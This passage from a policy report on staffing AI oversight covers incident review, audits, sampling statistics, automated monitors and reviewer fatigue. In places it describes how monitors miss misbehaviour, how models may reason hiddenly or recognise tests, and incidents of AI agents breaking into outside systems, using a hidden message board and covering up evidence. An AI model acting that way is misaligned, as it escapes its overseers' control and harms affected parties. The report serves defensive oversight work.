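Wider reporting also gives staff more to read. California sued OpenAI over about 80 alleged incidents. If staff spent 20 hours on each of 80 reports, reviewing one company's reports would take 1,600 hours, a full working year for one person. If they spent half an hour on each and then 100 hours on every tenth report, the total would be 840 hours, and the eight selected reports would each get five times as much time.

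SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to review every report from a developer. Members of the public can also report incidents through a portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but the Office does not have to read those reports. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, names the sorting of incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

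Staff should investigate ongoing harm first, since they may be able to stop it. Next should come faults that probably exist at other companies, because one investigation can then prevent several incidents. Staff should not rank incidents by damage alone, because that would have put the case of the OpenAI model that posted its results on GitHub near the bottom, although it revealed behaviour that the company's tests had missed.

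The number of reports a company files is also a poor measure of danger. A company that files 20 may be looking harder for problems than one that files none. If an overseer put companies under close monitoring for filing too many reports, companies would soon learn to look less.

### Asking companies directly

The EU's AI Office can request information from a company without waiting for an incident. A request states its purpose and sets a deadline. The Office can discuss the request with the company before sending it, and the Office's panel of independent scientists can ask it to send one.

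Sending the same questions to many companies makes their answers easy to compare. If checking each reply took 40 hours, 30 replies would take 1,200 hours, or about 4% of the examination time estimated earlier for the unit that evaluates frontier models. The threat of a fine for misleading answers discourages lying, but a company can't report facts it doesn't have. Before Anthropic reviewed its past tests, for example, it could have answered in good faith, but incorrectly, that models had no internet access during them.

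Asking a company for evidence that its controls work is more useful than asking what controls it has. For example, an examiner could ask when someone last tried to reach the internet from inside each test environment, and what happened. A company that has never tried this would have to say so.

### Employees who come forward

Whistleblowers can disclose what their managers know but leave out of reports. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and normally share the reports with directors every quarter.

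These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who came across the agents' message board while repairing a server might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53, but a serious danger may not violate any law. CalMatters reports that the November recommendations would extend the protections to contractors and former employees.

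A good tip saves a small office a lot of work, because it can include the test, the date and the names of the people who were worried. But insiders can't report a fault that none of them has noticed. Anonymity also gives them little protection if only four people know the reported fact.

### Internal audit

Listed companies and banks routinely have internal auditors, who examine how the company manages its risks. They report directly to the board, so the managers they examine can't easily suppress the findings. The EU's code of practice requires its signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company handles systemic risks adequately, but doesn't specify who.

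Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare what such auditors could examine.

| What auditors examine | Example | How fast findings go out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether tests of dangerous abilities reflect its real behaviour | Fast | High |
| The systems around it | Logs, access controls and incident response | Moderately fast | Medium |
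| Decision-making | Who can stop a release, and whether warnings reach them | Slowly | Low |

Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that pace, a yearly audit of the newest model would miss about two of every three releases. An audit of who can stop a release would probably still be accurate a year later, and it might also have detected OpenAI's decision to continue testing after the June alert.

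Outside auditors are more independent, but giving them technical information creates a greater security risk. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed arrangement, in which a permanent head of audit inside the company brings in outside specialists and decides how much each may see. They offer no evidence of how this proposal would work at an AI company, and the company would still pay even a very independent head of audit.

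The most useful part of an internal audit for an overseer may be the list of findings that management has not yet dealt with. At Pirbright, people had known for years that the drains needed replacing. An inspector could have learned this in a few minutes from a list of overdue repairs, without examining the pipes. The overseer can then repeat a few randomly chosen audits to check the auditors' conclusions.

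### Random samples

Arms inspectors have a well-developed method for checking declarations they can't simply trust. Suppose a country declares 300 canisters, each containing 0.8 kg of plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg as roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb. To divert that much by emptying canisters, the country would have to empty ten and falsify their labels. Inspectors therefore need to check enough canisters to be likely to open at least one of the ten. The number is approximately

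n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

where *N* is the number of items, *D* the number falsified, and *β* the chance of missing all of them that the inspectors will accept. The formula follows from the chance of missing a single item. If inspectors check a share n/N of the canisters, any one falsified canister escapes with probability 1 − n/N, and all *D* escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting that equal to *β* and solving for *n* gives the formula.

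The table shows the checks needed among 300 items for a 95% chance of finding at least one that is false.

| Falsified items | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 285 |
| 3 | 190 |
| 10 | 78 |
| 30 | 29 |
| 100 | 9 |

The same method could test whether an AI company reports its incidents honestly. If the company's internal log has 300 entries and it has misdescribed ten to the overseer, an examiner who checks 78 entries will probably find at least one of the ten. At an hour per entry, this takes about two weeks. If the company has misdescribed only one entry, the examiner has to check almost the whole log to be as likely to find it.

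Larger collections need few extra checks if the share of false entries stays the same. If 1,000 of 30,000 entries are false, the examiner needs 90 checks instead of 78, but if only ten are false, the number rises to 7,766.

Reviewing a random 1% of agents' transcripts gives a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100 bad episodes, but only a 1% chance of catching a bad episode that happens once. Sampling therefore suits violations that a company or a model repeats, but offers almost no protection against a single catastrophic act.

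Even a 1% sample can be a lot to read. If a company's agents produced 300,000 episodes a day, three of them bad, a 1% sample would be 3,000 transcripts, which would take 500 hours a day to read at ten minutes each. If the AI Office's unit spent all its 28,800 hours a year on this company, it could read about 0.16% of the episodes and would take about seven months on average to find its first bad one.

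Examiners can catch more bad episodes by sampling more heavily where the danger seems greatest. Suppose 3,000 of the daily episodes involve agents with passwords and internet access, and an examiner can read 300 transcripts a day. Taking all 300 from this group would raise the chance of catching any particular bad episode within it from 0.1% to 10%. Some of the sample should still come from the other episodes, in case the examiner is wrong about where the danger lies.

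The company must hand over its complete list before it learns which items the inspectors want, or it could correct only those. The method's main weakness is that it misses anything not on the list. For example, nobody had listed the agents' message board at OpenAI, so no sample could have included it.

A country might also take about 27 grams from every canister instead of emptying ten. Every canister inspectors checked would then be short, but they would notice only if their instruments could detect 27 grams missing from 800. Similarly, a chatbot might be slightly manipulative in millions of conversations. Every transcript would contain the fault, but a person reading one would probably see nothing wrong, so examiners would need a more precise measurement instead of a larger sample.

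### Inspecting chips

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a way for governments to verify that nobody is secretly carrying out a large AI training run that breaks agreed rules. Software built into each chip used for training would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory, and the developer would keep records that can prove how it trained the model in the snapshot. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could collect a large number of chips outside the system.

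Inspectors are likely to detect a large training run by checking a small random sample of chips, because such a run has to use many chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 for a forbidden run lasting three months. Inspecting 300 chips at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000. If the company used only ten chips to make detection harder, the same run would take about 25 years.

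The design does not cover what people or agents do with a permitted model. OpenAI models in a cyber evaluation caused the damage at Hugging Face, and snapshots of their weights would have revealed nothing about the attack. Like compute thresholds, the design is also less useful when developers improve models through smaller amounts of later training.

Shavit's proposal left several technical problems open. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud worked on one of them, how a developer can prove which data produced a particular model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways for countries to check one another, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. Overseers cannot yet rely on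 much of the technology because it still has to be built or thoroughly tested.

### Automated checks

Software can examine every episode, which removes the main weakness of sampling. But because bad episodes are rare, most flags can be false alarms. Suppose three of the 300,000 daily episodes in the earlier example are bad, and the software flags 90% of the bad episodes and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 2.7 real flags and 300 false alarms a day, so only about one flag in 112 is real. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 50 hours a day, or the work of 11 or 12 full-time staff over a year.

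| Assumptions | Real flags a day | False alarms a day | Flags for each real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2.7 | 300 | 112 |
| Software catches 99% of bad episodes | 3.0 | 300 | 102 |
| Software flags 0.01% of harmless episodes | 2.7 | 30 | 12 |
| 30 bad episodes a day instead of three | 27 | 300 | 12 |

Reducing false alarms saves far more staff time than catching a few more bad episodes. It can also improve the quality of reviews, because reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. A company can add a second program to review the first one's flags. If the second program passes on 90% of the real flags and 5% of the false alarms, people read about 17 flags a day, and one in seven is real. But the two programs together would miss about 208 bad episodes a year, compared with 110 for the first program alone.

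Anthropic's published figures suggest very heavy filtering of this kind. Of the roughly 100,000 transcripts its software flags each week, about 50 reach a person. Even at an hour each, reading them is little more than one person's job, so the company could also have people check some of the discarded flags. If they read a random 300 of those and found nothing serious, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% were serious. That would still allow for almost 1,000 serious cases a week among the discarded flags, so an overseer should ask for a larger sample or one that concentrates on agents with wide access.

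OpenAI's reasoning monitor covers all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools, but it can still miss misbehaviour. To estimate the detection rate, a company can plant known bad episodes among the real ones and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 90 out of 100, the true rate for episodes of that kind is probably between 82% and 95%. This test reveals little about how well the monitor catches kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to plant.

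Outside testers, including staff from METR, have found weaknesses in internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI. Automated checks, samples and later investigations all depend on records of agents' activity. METR wants companies to protect the tools that make these records as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

### Why AISI expects checks to become harder

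UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews and a review of research. It finds that existing methods largely work well for today's systems but depend on properties future systems may lack. Monitors can examine a model's internal computations, the reasoning it writes out, its actions, and its messages to other AI systems. AISI identifies more than 20 ways these sources could become less informative, and considers newer methods too immature to make up for the loss.

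Written reasoning is among the most useful sources, but it may also be one of the least secure, because developers could adopt designs in which a model reasons entirely in its internal state, leaving no text for a monitor to read. The experts disagree about whether such designs will replace today's, and about whether monitoring actions alone, with the power to block or reverse suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm.

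A model's written reasoning is useful to a monitor if it helps the monitor catch more bad episodes, even if some of the explanations are untrue. Reed and colleagues are sceptical of such reasoning because a model's explanation of its decision isn't necessarily connected to the truth. However, OpenAI's estimate that a reasoning monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in suggests that it can help. An overseer could ask companies to test this with each new model by running the monitor on the same planted episodes with and without the reasoning.

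UK AISI reports that models are also getting better at recognising tests and changing their behaviour during them. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, an examiner learns little about how it will behave with customers. Planted episodes from older models may have a similar weakness, since newer models may misbehave in less obvious ways.

AISI warns that some of the loss could go unnoticed. In the earlier example, if the software's detection rate fell from 90% to 60%, total flags would fall only from about 303 to 302 a day. Reviewers would confirm about 13 bad episodes a week instead of 19, and could easily conclude that the agents were behaving better.

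### Escalation triggers and the staff to respond

Broad monitoring is useful only if someone can follow up on what it finds, so each escalation trigger needs a response and an estimate of the staff time it will take. The hours below are invented except in the first row, which assumes one hour for each remaining log entry.

| Trigger | Response | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| One false entry in a sample of 78 from a log of 300 | Check the other 222 entries | 222 hours |
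| An agent gains unauthorised access to an outside system | Three people investigate for six weeks | 720 hours |
| Software catches fewer than 80 of 100 planted episodes | Limit the agents' connections and test the software again | 80 hours |
| An incident report arrives a week late | Interview staff and inspect the incident log | 120 hours |

A trigger that is too sensitive will overwhelm the office. If every real flag in the earlier example led to a 720-hour investigation, the investigations would take about 710,000 hours a year. The trigger in the table should fire much less often, because it requires access to somebody else's system.

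Suppose it fires four times a year across all the companies. The investigations would take 2,880 hours, a tenth of the AI Office unit's examination time, but each one needs three people immediately. The unit's 36 staff supply the equivalent of 18 full-time examiners, so keeping three free would reserve a sixth of its capacity. If the incidents were independent, two or more investigations would overlap about 8% of the time, or four weeks a year. Keeping six people free would be enough on all but about four days a year, but would reserve a third of the unit's capacity.

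Three examiners seems better for an office of this size, provided it can borrow more. Incidents are unlikely to be independent, since finding a fault at one company should prompt checks at others. The AI Office could agree in advance to borrow examiners from AISI, and complete their security checks and confidentiality agreements before it needs them.

Between investigations, reserve staff can plant test episodes, reread discarded flags or repeat internal audits, because this work can wait six weeks when an investigation starts. They should not sort incoming incident reports, or the office will stop noticing new problems while it investigates an old one.

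If a trigger fires while all the reserve examiners are busy, a temporary restriction could require the company to cut the system's outside connections until examiners are free, for at most 14 days. The limit would prevent an understaffed office from keeping a system offline indefinitely.

California may soon need such a reserve. Its November report proposes letting officials halt a model immediately on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Developers could challenge these orders in court, and the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate after each one. Without spare staff, the Office would have to take people off incident reports to defend the order and investigate.

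## How fatigue, long shifts and false alarms weaken monitoring

An examiner may notice less after an hour at a screen, at the end of a working day, or after a hundred false alarms in a row. The staffing calculations so far treat every hour of an examiner's time as equally good. Most of the research on these effects is about people who watch radar, read X-rays, inspect kitchens or answer hospital alarms. Some of its best-known findings look weaker in real workplaces than in the laboratory.

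### Attention during a long watch

In the Second World War, Allied aircrews watched radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. According to the National Academies' *Workload Transition*, they were well trained and clearly motivated but missed more and more signals as a watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to find the best shift length for them. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, by Shalev, describes Mackworth's method, the Clock Test.

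In an experiment Mackworth published in 1948, observers spent two-hour sessions watching a six-inch pointer move round a dial in small, regular jumps, and had to respond whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and roughly a quarter or more in each later half-hour. Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes. Some employers still follow similar rules, such as giving airport baggage screeners a break every 20 to 30 minutes.

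In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) doubt that these rules rest on good evidence. They found 608 studies of falling vigilance, but only four of people doing their real jobs. A brief wartime report on radar operators found a clear decline, while studies of air traffic radar and baggage screening found none. In the fourth study, Norwegian radiologists detected about 5% fewer cancers after 100 cases, but their false alarms also fell by 19%.

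Their own study covered 360 experts who read the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in the English breast screening programme. The experts' detection of cancer did not fall as they read 200 cases in a row, which took most of them more than two hours. They also got faster, from 74 seconds per woman to 55, and called back fewer women for further tests (down from 4.66% to 3.24%). Almost all of that reduction was in false alarms.

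The two results are compatible if pace matters. The radiologists worked at their own speed and took breaks when they wanted, while Mackworth's observers could not pause the test. Someone who watches an AI agent live is like Mackworth's observers, because the agent keeps working even when the person stops paying attention. Someone who reads flagged transcripts is closer to the radiologists. An overseer should therefore keep live watches short but let transcript readers choose their own breaks. However, the English study does not support long days, because it measured sessions of an hour or two.

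### Rare events

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), observers looked for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. When half of the images contained a tool, they missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, and they decided much sooner that an image contained no tool. In the 1% condition, each of the 12 observers viewed 2,000 images, so each saw only about 20 tools.

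Training does not seem to stop people from missing rare targets. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that professional screeners miss them too. In a baggage-screening phone game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

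*If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports an experiment in a working hospital that is especially useful for overseers. The researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of all the cases the radiologists saw during that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 planted cases in one sitting, knowing that it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work, so those seven were not especially hard to see.

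The two settings differed in more than how common cancer was, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. Other researchers have failed to find the effect or have explained it differently. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices did not miss more lesions when lesions were rare, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. Some laboratory misses are slips by people who are used to pressing the "nothing there" button, and they can correct these if the experiment allows it. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention. The choice of remedy depends on the cause, but the hospital result alone is a good reason for caution.

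Suppose a company tests its reviewers on transcripts, half of them bad, and they catch 88% of the bad ones. If rarity affects transcript review as it affects mammogram reading, the same reviewers might catch only 70% in their ordinary work, where bad transcripts are rare. If reviewers see only what software flags, and the software flags 90% of bad transcripts, the company would believe it detects 79% of them when it actually detects 63%. A fair test has to hide the bad transcripts among a realistic number of harmless ones.

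### Inspections late in the day

Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel analyzed about 12,000 food-safety inspections in three American states for *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020). Inspectors cited roughly 4% fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day. They also cited fewer when an inspection might keep them past their usual finishing time. The online supplement reports 5,328 first inspections of the day and 3,618 second ones, so the comparison does not depend on a few unusually long days.

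Inspectors also found more violations at a restaurant when the one they had visited just before had poor or worsening hygiene. Similarly, an examiner may be stricter with an AI company after visiting a badly run one, and too relaxed after visiting a well-run one.

Studies of this kind need careful interpretation because managers rarely schedule work at random. In a 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings, judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end. Critics pointed out that prisoners without lawyers, who tend to lose, usually came last. Food inspectors might similarly leave easy visits until the afternoon. A 4% effect is more believable than the parole result, and an overseer can correct it with almost no effort by putting the riskiest company first in the day and changing the order at each round of visits.

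### Alarms in hospitals

Hospital monitors trigger an alarm when a patient's heartbeat, breathing or blood oxygen leaves a set range. For a 2014 study, Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded the alarms from 77 intensive-care beds in San Francisco for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million, many of them silent. Each bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes. The researchers reviewed 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false.

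The usual explanation for slow responses is that staff stop trusting alarms. In a 1995 laboratory experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, most people answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true, so if 25% were true, they answered about 25%. In 2015, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues reported that nurses they had filmed in a children's hospital responded more slowly after many needless alarms in the previous two hours.

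Their larger 2017 study, with 551 hours of video, did not find that link again, as the number of recent needless alarms made no clear difference to response times. Fewer than 1% of the alarms needed any action, and nurses typically took about ten minutes to respond. Response times did rise during the shift, from about six minutes in the second hour to 14 in the eighth. When an alarm signalled a possibly fatal heart rhythm, nurses responded in about a minute.

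So the nurses seem to have sorted the alarms, quickly answering those that were likely to matter, rather than simply ignoring them. Reviewers of AI agents can do the same only if each flag shows how serious the suspected behaviour is and what the agent could reach. In the earlier example, where one flag in 112 was real, reviewers would have no reason to hurry to any flag if they all looked the same.

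### The night Jeffrey Epstein died

The financier Jeffrey Epstein died by suicide in a federal jail in New York on 10 August 2019, while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. He was one of the best-known prisoners in the country, and the jail held him in a locked unit with strict rules for watching him. *Investigation and Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons’ Custody, Care, and Supervision* (US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, 2023) describes how nearly all of that monitoring failed within one day.

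Staff had to walk past every cell at least twice an hour and count the prisoners five times a day. After an incident in July, the jail's psychologists had also told more than 70 employees by email that Epstein needed a cellmate. On 9 August his cellmate left for another prison. The move had been announced in two emails the day before, but nobody assigned a replacement, and the jail had no list of alternative cellmates.

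One of the people guarding the unit that evening normally worked in the warehouse. He had started a voluntary overtime shift at midnight, worked his regular shift from 8 a.m., and then agreed to a third shift when a supervisor called. He told investigators he had felt pressured to accept. By the next midnight he had worked 24 hours, and he said nobody did the 10 p.m. count because everyone was tired.

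Two other guards covered the rest of the night. According to Fortune (2023), one was on a fifth straight day of overtime, and the other was working a mandatory second eight-hour shift. They sat at a desk about 15 feet from Epstein's cell, searched the internet, and appeared to be asleep between about 1 and 3 a.m. Nobody entered his part of the unit for almost eight hours, from about 10:40 p.m. until breakfast at 6:30 a.m.

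The paperwork showed a normal night because one officer had filled in more than 75 entries for rounds that never took place, and the pair had signed for all three overnight counts. The forms were supposed to hang at the far end of each corridor, so that staff had to walk past the cells to sign them, but that night the forms were at the desk. A supervisor came at about 4 a.m. and talked to the two officers for a few minutes, but did not look at the cells.

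The jail had a chance to notice that the unit was not really counting its prisoners. One prisoner had moved out that afternoon, leaving 72, but the unit reported 73 at 10 p.m. and again at midnight. A control-room officer altered the 10 p.m. slip instead of asking for a new count. The midnight supervisor spotted the error and corrected the computer record, but did not know whether anyone counted again.

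About half of the jail's cameras, including nearly all those around the unit, had also stopped recording on 29 July, and staff did not find out until 8 August. The jail had ordered a replacement system almost a year earlier. Technicians came from other prisons to install it, but managers sometimes assigned them to empty guard posts instead.

Tiredness does not fully explain the missed rounds. One officer said she had never done rounds every 30 minutes in that unit, even on ordinary shifts, and a colleague had seen others skip them. The Inspector General blames negligence and misconduct as well as short staffing. More staff would have ended the 24-hour shift, but the added officers might well have learned to skip rounds too.

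An AI company could repeat several of these failures. If reviewers only tick a box to show that they reviewed a transcript, a tired reviewer can tick it without reading. The company's software can instead record which transcripts a reviewer opened and for how long, and an examiner can look for impossible entries, such as 40 long transcripts approved in ten minutes. The altered count slip suggests that small discrepancies in these records should be examined before anyone can change the records to remove them.

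### Approving an agent's requests

Many AI agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. The person who answers these requests is the closest equivalent to a guard, but usually has other work to do. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of them.

That figure could be high even if people read every request, although it is often taken as proof that they don't. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of them. A company could measure attention by planting harmless imitations of dangerous requests and counting how many of the imitations people approve.

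In Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy, new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving each step to watching the whole task and stepping in when something looks wrong. This may be a sensible way to use limited attention, provided that no single step can do serious damage before the user reacts.

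Checking an AI system's advice is hard even for people who know the subject. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, six cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The trial was small and used written cases. The doctors were free to reject the advice, but many did not.

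The easiest improvement is to ask people for permission less often. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that confining Claude Code to approved files and network addresses reduced permission requests in its own use by 84%. A user who faced 100 requests a day would then face 16 and could read them properly. The hours in a staffing plan would not show this benefit of restriction.

### How many people one post takes

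A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If leave, illness and training take up a fifth of their paid time, it takes about 5.3, close to the 5.5 calculated earlier from a 1,600-hour year. Keeping two people on watch together takes 10.5. The last column shows how many such posts the 36 people in the EU AI Office's unit for frontier models could fill if they did nothing else.

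| Arrangement | People per post | Posts that 36 people could fill |
|---|---|---|
| One person on watch, no absences | 4.2 | 8 |
| One person on watch, with leave and training | 5.3 | 6 |
| Two people on watch together | 10.5 | 3 |

Managers who budget for four people to staff a post around the clock are relying on overtime. Even with nobody away, each person must work 42 hours a week. If one is on leave, the other three work 56 hours each, and if another falls ill, the remaining two work 84. The warehouse worker in New York worked a third shift because of this kind of shortage.

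A second person on the same watch is a weaker safeguard than it seems. The jail's rules required two people to sign each count, but the false counts had both signatures. Colleagues who share a desk get tired at the same hours and can agree to skip the same task. Searching in pairs did not help people find rare targets in Wolfe's laboratory experiments. Two reviewers who work separately, without seeing each other's answers, are a better use of the same money.

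The extra 5.3 people could also take turns with the first group. One person watches live agents for half an hour while the other reads flagged transcripts, and then they swap. Nobody watches for longer than Mackworth advised, and the pair reads for about 8,700 hours a year, enough for about 52,000 transcripts at ten minutes each.

### Different weaknesses in close and broad monitoring

The main dangers in close monitoring are boredom and familiarity. Most nights nothing happens, so the watcher comes to expect nothing. An examiner who has seen the same company's agents produce the same odd log entry for months may stop asking what causes it, as people at Davis-Besse did with the rust. More staff would not solve this if they all became used to the site. Bringing in someone new for a week helps more, as does giving the regular examiners a task that makes them look at the system differently,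 such as trying to find a fault in a monitor.

In broad monitoring, the main problem is caseload. An examiner with 30 companies and a deadline has little time to get bored, but has a strong incentive to accept a plausible answer and move on. The food inspectors who recorded fewer violations near the end of their day were doing broad monitoring. More staff, or fewer questions per company, would help directly.

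Live monitoring and flag review can also both fail in the same team. If a company moves people from the live watch to clear a backlog of flags, the remaining watchers work longer shifts and reviewers still rush through the flags. The New York jail did much the same when it used camera technicians as guards, which filled a post for the night but left the cameras broken for longer.

### Limits on working hours

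American nuclear plants may not let control-room operators, security officers and certain other staff work more than 16 hours in any 24, 26 hours in any 48, or 72 hours in any seven days. These workers must also get a break of at least ten hours between most shifts. A plant can waive the limits only in special circumstances, such as a threat to safety or security.

These limits apply to volunteers too. At the jail, a union agreement ordinarily required seven and a half hours off between shifts, but employees could ask for an exception. People who need the money or don't want to disappoint a supervisor will ask for one. An AI company should expect ambitious staff to do the same during an important training run.

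A company that limits hours also has to decide what happens when no rested staff are available. For the highest risk tier, the safest rule is to stop the agents until someone rested can monitor them. Short staffing then halts work, which gives the managers who decide on hiring a reason to add staff. For lower tiers, the company could let the agents continue without outside connections.

### Planted test cases

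Airports in many countries insert false images of guns and explosives into the X-ray pictures of real bags. The screener learns at once whether an image was a test, and American screeners who do badly over a month have to retrain. An AI company could likewise plant fake bad transcripts among the flagged ones its reviewers check, which would soon expose any reviewer who approves everything unread.

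Planting cases may also help people notice more of the real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for the letters T and O among similar shapes. In one experiment, adding planted targets with feedback raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant rise in false alarms. But in another experiment, where every planted target was the same letter, students got no better at finding the other letter. Eye tracking suggested they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often.

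Planting examples of agents that steal passwords might train reviewers to spot only password theft, which would be a serious limitation for AI oversight. A company should vary the planted cases widely and add new kinds after every incident, including incidents at other companies.

Other studies have found smaller benefits. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe tried seven remedies and that only bursts of common targets with feedback raised detection, but they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a 2016 study of simulated breast screening, found that planted cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each image.

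The number of planted cases also matters. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues added 50 planted images to every 250 real ones, so one image in six was a test. A reviewer who reads 36 flags a day at ten minutes each would need about seven planted flags to match that ratio, adding 70 minutes of work. Two a day would add only 20 minutes and would be enough to measure the reviewer's attentiveness over a few months, but nobody knows whether it would improve it.

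### Caps on flags

If 60 flags arrive in a day, a reviewer with six hours to read them has six minutes for each instead of ten. Capping reviews at 36 a day keeps ten minutes for each but leaves 24 flags unread. Without a rule for handling those 24, the cap only hides the shortage of review time.

A company could pause each agent whose flag is waiting to be read. If it has 30,000 agents, pausing 24 is a small loss, and it gives managers a reason to improve the software or hire another reviewer. Reviewers should prioritize flags by what the agent can reach, and choose a few at random. The company should also tell its overseer how many flags went unread each week, because a growing number is an early sign that the team is too small.

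### Letting AI read first

An AI system that sorts flags before people see them does not tire, and it can remove most of the false alarms. Reviewers may also miss fewer of the real cases that reach them, because those cases are no longer rare once they make up one flag in seven instead of one in 112.

Reviewers may defer to software that suggests a judgement. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level graded about 80% correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced got 45%. A reviewer who defers this much adds little to the software's judgement, although the company would still count the case as reviewed by a person.

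Automated monitors also miss things. In 2026 Anthropic introduced a classifier that can approve or block Claude Code's actions in place of the user. It blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It may still do better than a user who approves nearly everything. To compare the two fairly, researchers could give ordinary users the same 52 cases, hidden among their normal requests.

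A company can reduce reviewers' deference to the software by hiding its verdict until they have written down their own judgement. This takes longer because reviewers have to read the transcript without a summary, so a small team might do it for one flag in five and compare the results. If reviewers disagree with the software much more often when they cannot see its verdict, their agreement on the other four flags is weak evidence that the software was right.
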